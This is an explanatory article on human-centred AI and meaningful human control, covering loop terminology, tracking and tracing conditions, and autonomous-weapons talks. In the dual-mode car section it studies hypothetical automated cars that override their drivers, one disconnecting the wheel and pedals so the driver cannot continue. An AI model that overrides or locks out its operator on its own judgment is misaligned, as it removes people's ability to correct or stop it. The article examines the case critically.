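# Human-centred AI and meaningful human control: from the human in the loop to organisations, ecosystems and society

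## What is human-centred AI, and what does "in the loop" mean?

Human-centred AI is the design philosophy that AI should amplify human abilities, serve human needs and remain under human direction. It grew out of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and its main frameworks date from 2019 and 2020. The safeguard most people associate with it is the "human in the loop", a person who must act, usually by approving the system's output, before it takes effect. This is one form of human oversight, in which people who can intervene to reduce harm deliberately monitor an AI system. Researchers disagree about how much a single checker can achieve, and some now want oversight to extend beyond the individual to organisations, ecosystems of organisations and society.

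Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave the philosophy its best-known form. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) asked designers to aim for both a high level of human control and a high level of automation, and to judge the result by whether it is reliable, safe and trustworthy. Even this early account did not rely only on the person operating the system. In it, reliability comes from engineering practice, such as audit trails that let people reconstruct a failure. Safety comes from managers who invite reports of problems and near misses, and trustworthiness comes from outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers.

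In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the human factors researcher Wei Xu (2026) similarly describes AI that people develop for and with humans, so that it empowers them and does not harm or replace them. His framework is a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics, and a project has to attend to all three. A team that neglects ethics risks doing harm, and one that neglects human factors builds something people will not adopt. A team that neglects the technology may end up with a well-intentioned product that does not scale.

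Both men argued against design that starts from what the technology can do. Xu compares the present with the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines largely for experts and human-centred design arose as a correction. Shneiderman opposes what he calls an "autonomy-first" approach, as he did in public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who favoured software agents that use knowledge of their user's interests to take the initiative. His essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Human-Centered AI*, compares two ways to help an old person clear up after dinner. An autonomy-first designer builds a robot that clears the table and fills the dishwasher. Shneiderman would put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in unaided.

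Human-centred AI overlaps with value alignment, the effort to make a system's aims match human values. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (2023), written by 26 experts, treats alignment as one part of human-centred design. In addition to alignment, human-centred AI covers who can direct the system and who can correct it when it goes wrong.

### From one scale to two

For decades engineers pictured automation as a single scale from full human control to full computer control. The standard version is a list of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person, and at level 10 it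 decides everything and ignores the human. Each step up leaves the person with less control. The Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern, from no automation to full autonomy.

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels of automation more seriously than anyone expected, and in 2012 the US Defense Science Board called them unproductive as a basis for planning. Shneiderman objects that a single scale treats more automation as less human control, so designers only decide how much control to give up and don't look for designs that give the user more of both.

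He therefore drew two axes, one for human control and one for automation, which leaves four corners:

- High control, high automation: a digital camera. It sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture in advance, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to move the focus.
- Low control, high automation: an airbag or a pacemaker. There is no time for anyone to intervene, so the safety has to come from design, testing and monitoring beforehand.
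- High control, low automation: a bicycle or a piano. People want the skill, and a machine that did the playing would defeat the purpose.
- Low control, low automation: a clock or a mousetrap. Land mines belong here too.

Shneiderman uses devices that give pain relief after surgery to show how the same product can have any of the four combinations of automation and human control. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could vary the dose by time of day and by readings from body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain a patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient judge this, but it needs a lock that blocks a further dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. In the fourth design, the patient keeps the trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and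 a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps for failures and unsafe use.

The framework needs most care where automation is high and human control is low. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats this combination as dangerous and gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman is more lenient and accepts airbags, for example, but he warns against excessive automation. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that its automatic flight-control software could not fail. The manual did not mention the software, and nobody had trained the pilots to switch to manual override. Shneiderman also warns against giving people so much control that they can make deadly mistakes. In those cases he wants more automation, such as an ignition lock that stops a drunk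 driver from starting the car.

Missy Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, used Shneiderman's ideas on interfaces in her classes but told a reporter, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that his claim to a fresh perspective "simply is not true". The roboticist Robin Murphy also saw imperfections in the model but said she knew of nothing better. A more practical problem is that the axes have no units. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, and without them two careful readers can put the same device in different places. He gives spell checking as an example of automation that preserves the user's control, while the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places a word processor with a spell-checker under low automation and low control. The diagram is useful for showing that a design with more of both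 may exist, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular system has enough of either.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The loop terms are narrower and describe when the person acts. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes three arrangements, and a bank that uses software to decide on loans can illustrate them.

With a human in the loop, the software reads a loan application, estimates the risk and proposes a refusal. A loan officer then opens the file and confirms, changes or rejects the proposal. The applicant hears nothing until the officer has decided. This is level 5 on the old scale.

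With a human on the loop, the software grants and refuses loans by itself. The officer monitors its decisions on a screen, looks into unusual ones and can halt the software or overturn a result.

A human in command works at a greater distance and may never see a loan application. She decides whether and for which loans the bank uses the software, perhaps for small loans but not mortgages, how far the loan officers may depart from its proposals, and when to withdraw it. For the Commission, the role also includes monitoring the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects.

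Official definitions of "on the loop" differ somewhat. The Commission's covers intervention during the system's design and monitoring while it runs. For AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, the term means that the system acts automatically and a person can reverse the action later. By then, the loan applicant has already been refused and may have lost the house to another buyer. The Commission considers a human in every decision cycle to be in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and asks for more testing and stricter governance where people can oversee less. AESIA, however, usually recommends having a human in every decision cycle for high-risk uses, even at high volume. In one of its examples, which is similar to the loan case, software proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official checks each amount against the family's circumstances because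 the decision is not urgent and has important consequences.

The loan officer in these examples is an overseer, the person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which AESIA's guide reproduces, requires that providers enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong.

### Where the phrase comes from

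The confusion over "in the loop" is partly historical, because three groups of people have used the phrase for different things. The oldest use comes from control engineering. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) describes "in the loop" as originally an engineering term for a person who could halt a system. Aviation and nuclear power have long required such a person at specific points, according to IEEE's *Human In The Loop*.

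Military use made the phrase political. In May 2009 a US Air Force planning document for drones announced that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* from Intentful links the change to staffing, because fifty combat air patrols would need 150 pilots instead of 570 if one pilot could handle several aircraft. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning against autonomous weapons, used the wording to formally divide weapons into those with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. A Carnegie Council publication suggests that policymakers may have adopted "on the loop" to move people further from the system. The staffing figures are consistent with this, but they suggest that the motive was saving on pilots more than any view about who should decide.

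In machine learning, "human in the loop" has a much looser meaning, covering people who label training data or grade a model's answers as well as people who review its output in use. Someone who labels old loan files helps shape the software trained on them but cannot stop it from refusing an applicant. A company that advertises a human in the loop may mean someone who helped train the system or someone who reviews its output.

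Even within one of these traditions, "in the loop" can be ambiguous. Providence's *how much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) points out that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. When a pilot picks a target and releases a weapon that then steers itself, a human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision, but not if it starts at the moment of release. The same problem arises in everyday uses of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. An agent that handles loans might request documents, query a credit register, write to the applicant and draft the decision. An officer who approves only the last step is in the loop for the decision but not for the earlier steps.

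Several writers want to reverse the phrase "human in the loop" or drop it. Shneiderman sees it as a grudging concession from people who would prefer a system that needed nobody, and proposes the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), whose glossary has an entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, held a conference in 2022 under much the same motto. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the US Defense Department to stop evaluating AI by this paradigm, because what matters is how and to what extent people retain control over a process, wherever they stand in relation to a decision. The criticism is sound up to a point, but the terms remain useful for saying when a person acts, as long as nobody takes them as evidence that the person's action makes a difference.

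### Tool or teammate

People who agree that humans should stay in charge of AI still disagree about whether to treat it as a partner. Many researchers in robotics and human factors do, and speak of human-AI teaming. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on human-centred AI, Shneiderman gives three reasons why he thinks this metaphor is harmful. First, computers bear no legal or moral responsibility, so the word "teammate" blurs who answers for a result; he approves of the US Air Force's decision to rename its unmanned aircraft "remotely piloted vehicles". Second, computers have abilities that people lack, and designers who imitate people waste them. For example, one team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages about what its camera showed, when the video itself would have given them more information sooner. Third, the creative work, including improving the tools,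 comes from people. He wants designers to build "supertools" and remotely operated devices instead, though he does not mind if users call their computers teammates.

In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2023) reply that teammates need not be equals. Human teams have leaders, and their members differ in authority and responsibility, so one can call an AI system a teammate and still insist that people lead and hold ultimate authority. They add that treating AI as a tool also has drawbacks. In a partly automated car, it leaves the driver supervising the machine, a role they call unsustainable, whereas sharing the driving might keep the driver involved. Treating AI as a teammate would also let designers draw on decades of research on how human teams share information and build trust.

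This answers the charge that teaming must mean a loss of control, but it does less to answer the other objections. However clear the chain of command, software cannot be held accountable for a mistake in the way that even the most junior member of a human team can. Xu and Gao also model the machine's side of the partnership on human information processing, which is the kind of imitation Shneiderman criticises. They concede that current systems fall far short of being effective teammates, and they offer a conceptual framework for co-driving but no experiment comparing it with the alternative. Experiments could settle whether the word "teammate" makes designers careless or users too trusting, but neither side's argument does.

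The two camps hold similar views on authority. Xu reads Shneiderman as allowing the teammate metaphor provided that humans have the final say, and Xu and Gao make human leadership a condition of teaming. Both camps make human authority a design requirement, but a person can have that authority without controlling the outcome. A loan officer who must clear three hundred files in a morning has the final say over each one, yet she may not control what is decided. Philosophers have approached the question of whether she does through conditions they call tracking and tracing.

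## When is human control meaningful?

Suppose that in one of the loan officer's three hundred files, the software has confused the applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name, and the officer confirms the refusal. She had less than a minute for the file and could not see where the risk estimate came from, so it seems unfair to blame her. The engineers never saw the application, and the manager who bought the software was counting on the officer to catch errors. If it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, the case is a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias described such gaps for learning machines in 2004. Three years later, Robert Sparrow argued that they rule out autonomous weapons, because the law of war requires that somebody can justly answer for the deaths a weapon causes.

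Meaningful human control is the kind of control that would close the responsibility gap. Campaigners against autonomous weapons made the phrase popular before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on the philosophy of free will and writing the theory as requirements that a designer could work to. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, but Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that control would matter even if they are right, because whoever is responsible ought to have the control that goes with that responsibility.

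### Guidance control

Compatibilists hold that a person is responsible for an action if reasons could govern what she did, even though the action has causes in her genes, upbringing and brain chemistry. This view suits the problem of machines because it does not require a special human power to escape causes. If responsibility depended on such a power, handing any decision to a machine would destroy responsibility for it.

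Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose the version by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 set out two conditions for what they called guidance control. Both conditions concern the mechanism, meaning the process that leads to the action.

The mechanism has to be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of circumstances it must recognise a strong reason to act or to hold back and produce the right behaviour. A man with severe agoraphobia may see somebody in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but still be unable to leave the house. He lacks guidance control because his phobia would keep him indoors however good the reason for going out. A single observation of what a mechanism did cannot show whether it is responsive enough, because that depends partly on what it would do if the reasons were different.

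The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A brainwashed person may reason well from beliefs that somebody else planted, but her actions then respond to reasons that are not hers. To own a mechanism, an agent must believe, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her morally for the effects. People can own even very crude mechanisms in this way. For example, someone who understands what a coin toss is and uses one to settle an important question is still responsible for the decision.

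### Tracking and tracing

When a person acts through a device, the device becomes part of the mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply both conditions to the whole sociotechnical system of people, rules and technology.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the *tracking* condition. A system meets this condition if its behaviour demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software or machinery separates the people from the effects.

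The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room during a final. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees the favourite serve for the match and turns off the television, sure that he will win. Later he does win. Her belief was true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same if he had gone on to lose, so she did not know that he would win.

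Machines can be right in the same accidental way. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

A system has to pass this test for both facts and reasons. In the loan case, responding to facts means that the estimate would change if the applicant's income were higher. Responding to reasons means that the refusals would change if the bank decided that a past illness should no longer count against anybody. The response need not be perfect, and how reliable it has to be depends on the purpose.

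Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who understands, or is in a position to understand, two things:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects, given her role.

A person can be responsible for harm without being in control when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot may find in an emergency that the cockpit software prevents him from doing what he ought to do. He is responsible if he skipped a check that would have revealed this, but the designers are responsible if they made such a check impossible.

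The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Between them they have all the necessary understanding, but no one person has enough of it to answer for the result. The bank is in much the same position if its engineers know how often the software confuses names and its officer knows only that the decision is hers.

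### Why a button is neither enough nor necessary

The officer who clicks "confirm" has causal control, since nothing happens until she clicks, but that is not enough to make her control meaningful. She may have no influence over steps that matter more, such as the choice of data. She may lack the information or alternatives to do anything but click, or have both but too little time to respond. If she would have clicked the same way for a creditworthy applicant, her click does not contribute to tracking, and if she does not understand the software, tracing cannot end with her. Criminal responsibility also usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so a court may be unable to convict someone who only pressed a button.

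Human control can also be meaningful without anyone pressing a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control in the moral sense allows for distance in space and time, whereas some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. An airbag, for example, inflates without anyone's approval. But it responds to the relevant fact, a collision, and to a reason everyone in the car shares, and its engineers can answer for it. Changing the surroundings can also help. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if planners give the car a separate lane.

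Removing the button puts a heavier burden on the people who act earlier. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedure before launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the principle but doubt that the procedure is enough. Before each use, a general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it could obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether her staff could switch it off and how well trained they were. She might not understand all of this, even if it were her official duty to do so.

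Meaningful control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is guilty because she has meaningful control over it.

### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count or what should happen when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose a way to order these reasons. They start from John Michon's work in traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (when to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). Under a scheme like this, a person can count as controlling a car merely because it goes where she told it to. They find this too weak, because she may understand nothing about how the car gets there. The scheme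 also allows software to count as a controller alongside people, although only people can be held accountable for the result.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore draw on the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that intentions can lie at different distances from an act, Michael Bratman separated intentions for the present from plans for the future, and Joseph Raz treated rules and norms as reasons for action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine these ideas into a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. When a car turns right, the nearest reason may be the driver's intention to steer right. More distant reasons are her intention to leave the motorway, then her plan to get home, and the most distant are the traffic laws and values of her society.

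Distant reasons are usually older and more complex, and they take effect through nearer ones, as a plan to go home does through a series of turns. Near reasons typically belong to the driver, while the most distant belong to legislators and the public. The scale depends only on the order of reasons, so the intention behind a steering command sent from Earth to a rover on Mars is still the nearest reason, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes later.

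### The dual-mode car

A dual-mode car can drive itself or leave the driving to a person. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot automated only part of the driving and required him to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla argued that the car had behaved within its known limits and that the driver had not been monitoring it despite several warnings.

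The car tracked the driver's nearest reasons well, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time, but so would an old car with no automation. His more distant reasons were to hand over the steering, as his long inactivity at the controls showed, and to arrive alive. The car did not track the second of these because it did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was in no state to step in. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane once he ignored its warnings. The driver was no longer looking after his own safety, and the car had not fully taken over that task. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap. They conclude that better automation can increase meaningful human control, which agrees with Shneiderman's view that a design can increase both automation and human control.

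It is harder to say who satisfied the tracing condition. The driver may have had no training in supervising such a car and no idea how badly he would perform if he had to take over suddenly, and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about how much the car depended on him. A manufacturer can know these limits well and still pass responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. Neither then meets the condition, because the company understands the limits but the driver bears the responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio cautiously infer that the driver may not have been fully responsible for the crash.

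To show how a better car might work, they propose a simple algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Of the reasons that pass the first rule, respond to the nearest.

In two hypothetical cases, a car overrides its driver because another reason outranks what the driver is trying to do. Lucy dislikes the autopilot and drives home manually through fog. The car leaves her in control until a wreck appears in her lane. Then it cuts the engine and steers around the wreck, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to go straight on. John reaches the same spot on autopilot and does not want to stop to help. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest. It does this because a legal duty to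 rescue outranks his plan to go home.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules treat a more distant reason as a more important one. Read literally, the rules would stop a driver from turning off on a whim to look at the sea if she had earlier planned to be home by seven. However, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate John's car, and they accept that another algorithm could give the driver more freedom.

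One might object that no car understands moral reasons well enough to rank them. One reply is that the system includes people, roads and signs as well as the car. For example, a car that stops at a red light responds to the traffic planners' reasons without understanding them.

### Four properties an engineer can check

Engineers cannot tell from the two conditions alone what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derive four more practical properties from the conditions and illustrate these properties with a dual-mode car and with software that selects job applicants. The software scores applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice in video interviews they record, having learned from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants receive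 an explanation of the scores.

| Property | Checks for the car | Checks for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain and stays inside it | Has the team defined the roads and conditions the car can handle, and the values it must respect there? What keeps it within those limits? | Which reasons of employers and applicants count? Has anyone asked whether the firm should use the software for this job at all? |
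| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | Can the driver and the car each assume that the other is in control? | Do applicants, employer and software mean the same thing by "teamwork" or "creativity"? |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Does a warning leave the driver enough time? Do drivers lose skill or attention through disuse? | Does the manager assess the candidates, or only sign the list? |
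| The system's actions link back to people who knew they were responsible | After a crash, can an investigator find the human decisions that led to it? | Do records show who set the pass mark and chose the training interviews, and did they know what was at stake? |

The moral domain extends the "operational design domain", a term from car engineering for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to work. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but they ought to use it on nails. Engineers can enforce some limits directly, for instance by fencing off an area electronically, but moral limits stay blurred because people disagree about them, so people have to decide when the system may depart from them.

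The third property has a simple form, which comes from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they are able to handle. Suppose a loan officer has authority over 300 files and is responsible for all of them, but may have time to examine only 20 properly. She would be a scapegoat for mistakes in the other 280, or what some writers call a "moral crumple zone", because she would be blamed for decisions she had no time to check.

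The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as its proposers admit. It requires a forward link, so that people know they are responsible when they decide, and a backward link, so that others can later find the decisions behind an outcome. Both links are hard to maintain when many people and interacting devices contribute to one result.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the four properties by argument and did not test them experimentally. They consider all four necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee such control. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough remains an open question, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to approve a system.

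Some researchers have since tried to measure control or make it easier to apply. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. He thinks such methods are still too specific to their fields, and proposes general principles and a framework for any autonomous system. Suryana (2026), at Delft, continues the work on cars in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

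### Which reasons count?

Veluwenkamp finds a central ambiguity in the theory, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows it. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but no normative reason if it stays dry.

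Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe their scale largely in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues from the theory's own foundations that tracking has to concern normative reasons instead. A drug addict's behaviour responds to what motivates her, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If guidance control means responsiveness to good reasons, tracking should mean the same. In the bank, the officer may mainly want to clear her queue before lunch, and software that served that wish would be tracking the wrong kind of reason.

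This creates a difficulty about responsibility, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use tracking partly to identify who is in control. Classical utilitarians believe that everybody has the same moral reason, which is to bring about the most happiness. If they are right, no reason belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so we cannot tell who controls a system from the fact that it tracks good reasons.

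Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Supporters of the theory can deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, which would contradict many ethical theories. They can go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they lose the support of the philosophy of responsibility. The third option, which he prefers, is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

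Veluwenkamp's solution is tidy, but it changes which systems count as being under meaningful human control. In the original theory, a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has meaningful control, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition. The commander is still to blame, because the weapon's actions can be traced to her. But "under meaningful human control" now implies that a system responds to good reasons, whereas the original theory was meant to keep control separate from whether the system's goals are good.

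Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects to normative reasons on other grounds. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education. The good reasons are all against the trip, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One remedy is to exclude the choice of destination from the car's moral domain. Another is to treat respect for an adult's choice as a normative reason in itself. Someone would then have to weigh that reason against the child's interests, which leads to Kozlovski's main argument.

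Kozlovski points out that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Someone deciding between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal either. More information or computing power may not change that. Tracking then has no single right answer to follow. A system could get around this by giving every reason a numerical weight. Kozlovski reads the proximity scale as an attempt to do so, but thinks that such numbers would often be invented. This criticism of the scale itself is too strong, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the order matters. It does apply to their algorithm, which gives no guidance when two reasons lie at the same distance.

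Tracing is also harder when the reasons do not favour either option. Suppose that, in such a case, software recommends giving a donated organ to patient A instead of patient B, and the doctor has to justify the decision. The software may correctly report that A is younger, which is relevant but does not explain why age outweighed everything in B's favour. Unless the doctor can see how the designers resolved such ties, she is passing on a choice she cannot defend. Some theorists think AI should make no recommendation in these cases. Kozlovski warns that this could make a system much less useful if the cases are common, and leaves the solution to future research.

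### One phrase, several meanings

A more basic complaint is that people mean different things by "meaningful human control". Calvert finds that interpretations have been diverging. For Asaro, it requires a person to decide shortly before each attack, while for Roorda, careful planning beforehand can be enough. A properly planned attack that a weapon carries out without an operator therefore meets Roorda's standard but not Asaro's.

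Human control can take more forms outside the military. In the bank, it could mean control over the training data, over each decision or over whether to use the software at all, and the engineers, the officer, the applicants or a regulator could hold it. The bank could have a great deal of control in one sense and almost none in another.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer part of this. Their conditions are more definite than the slogan. They also openly leave the choice of relevant reasons to a moral judgement that varies by setting. A care robot, for example, should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. A theory of control can reasonably leave the ethics of particular fields unsettled, but this means that a buyer or regulator learns very little from the label alone. A company that claims meaningful human control should have to say which people have it, whose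 reasons the system tracks and how the company established this.

### Could nobody be able to stop it?

Neither condition explicitly requires that a person be able to stop the system. Yet Davidovic (2023) reports that many scholars want human control so that someone can stop a mistaken attack, for example on a man with a carpet whom an algorithm has classified as a combatant. John's car is troubling in this respect because it responds to the law and to the interests of the crash victims, but he cannot make it drive on.

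Defenders can point out that tracking covers what the system would do if the reasons changed. A machine that keeps pursuing a fixed goal after everyone has changed their minds is not tracking their reasons, even if the goal happened to match them at first. Tracing, too, is more than a way of finding someone to blame afterwards, since according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

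These replies do not guarantee that anyone can intervene during use, since a designer could satisfy tracing by taking precautions before the system's release. The third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues comes closer, because it requires a reasonable way to overrule the AI. But only the "relevant" people must have this power, and they need not include the person present. Legislators could change the rule that John's car enforces and engineers could update its software, but neither change would help him that night. This hardly matters for an airbag, because the reasons for releasing it are simple and do not change during a crash. Where reasons can change faster than designers can revise a system, the ability to stop it should count as a separate requirement.

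### Beyond the operator

The theory also covers people who are not at the controls. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say these may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and allow a company, a society or a state to be in control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* applies the idea to city traffic and argues that people can stay in control even as drivers do less of the driving. Calvert describes two ways to improve control over automated cars. Designers, regulators and the public can change the rules and the design from a distance, and drivers can become better supervisors through training and experience.

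A bank may have reasons, and its software may track them, but the tracing condition still requires at least one human being who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. In the loan case, that person need not be the officer. It may well be the manager who decided that one person could clear three hundred files in a morning.

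## What has the demand for human control achieved for autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The demand for human control has shaped these talks and the text they produced in September 2026, but it has not led to a binding rule. Governments that accept the same wording still disagree about what it requires.

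### A phrase that many governments could accept

In 2013 the British government was assuring Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. The British campaign group Article 36 asked what the government meant by control, and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

The group later explained that the phrase rested on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. They also do not think that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts him to, without real awareness of the situation, is in control. Even in 2013, therefore, Article 36 did not consider a human in the loop to be enough.

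The phrase "meaningful human control" defined neither "meaningful" nor "control", which was useful early in the talks. Governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was or whether any existed, so a proposal to ban a precisely defined class of weapons would probably have stalled on the definition. Hardly any diplomat wanted to oppose meaningful control, so the talks could start from a shared principle and move on to what it required. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof attributed the phrase's popularity partly to its imprecision. But that imprecision also lets a government endorse the phrase without changing anything it does.

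### Judgment instead of control

The United States had already chosen different wording in a Defense Department directive of November 2012, reissued in 2023, which requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. Article 36, by contrast, preferred "meaningful" because it wanted a general standard that would not change with the context.

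The difference matters for a weapon like Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects. The American wording permits a commander to use such a weapon without approving each strike, if she has judged that the area, the time and the type of radar suit the mission. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it does not ban any class of them.

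Under Article 36's wording, whether a commander controls each attack depends on how much she knows about it. If the weapon patrols for twenty minutes over a valley where analysts have located one radar, she knows roughly what it will hit and when. If it searches a whole province for a day, she has authorised a series of attacks without knowing their targets, times or places, and it is hard to see how she controls each of them.

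### What the phrase could require

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the American directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to make the campaigners' phrase more precise. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they proposed three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
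- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted any definition of meaningful human control to take account of how armed forces already use weapons. Some campaigners had asked that a commander be fully aware of the target area during the attack and able to call it off. Ordinary artillery would not meet that requirement, because a gun crew often cannot see the target and nobody can recall a shell once it is fired.

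Their own version is much more permissive. It does not limit how long a weapon may search or how far it may travel, and it does not require that anyone be able to stop it after launch. What it permits depends almost entirely on how much a commander must know to be sure an attack is lawful. A strict reading would rule out the day-long search over a province, while a lax one would allow it.

Horowitz and Scharre also saw that people used the phrase in two ways. Some treated human control as a way to comply with the existing law of war. Others thought that law insufficient and wanted human control as an additional principle. Governments are still divided along this line.

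### Control before the last operator

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who studied how armed forces choose targets, thought the argument over definitions no longer reflected military practice. For example, a pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a planned target without ever seeing the building. He did not choose it and has no independent way of checking who is inside. If we look only at the pilot's part, humans seem to have very little control over ordinary bombing.

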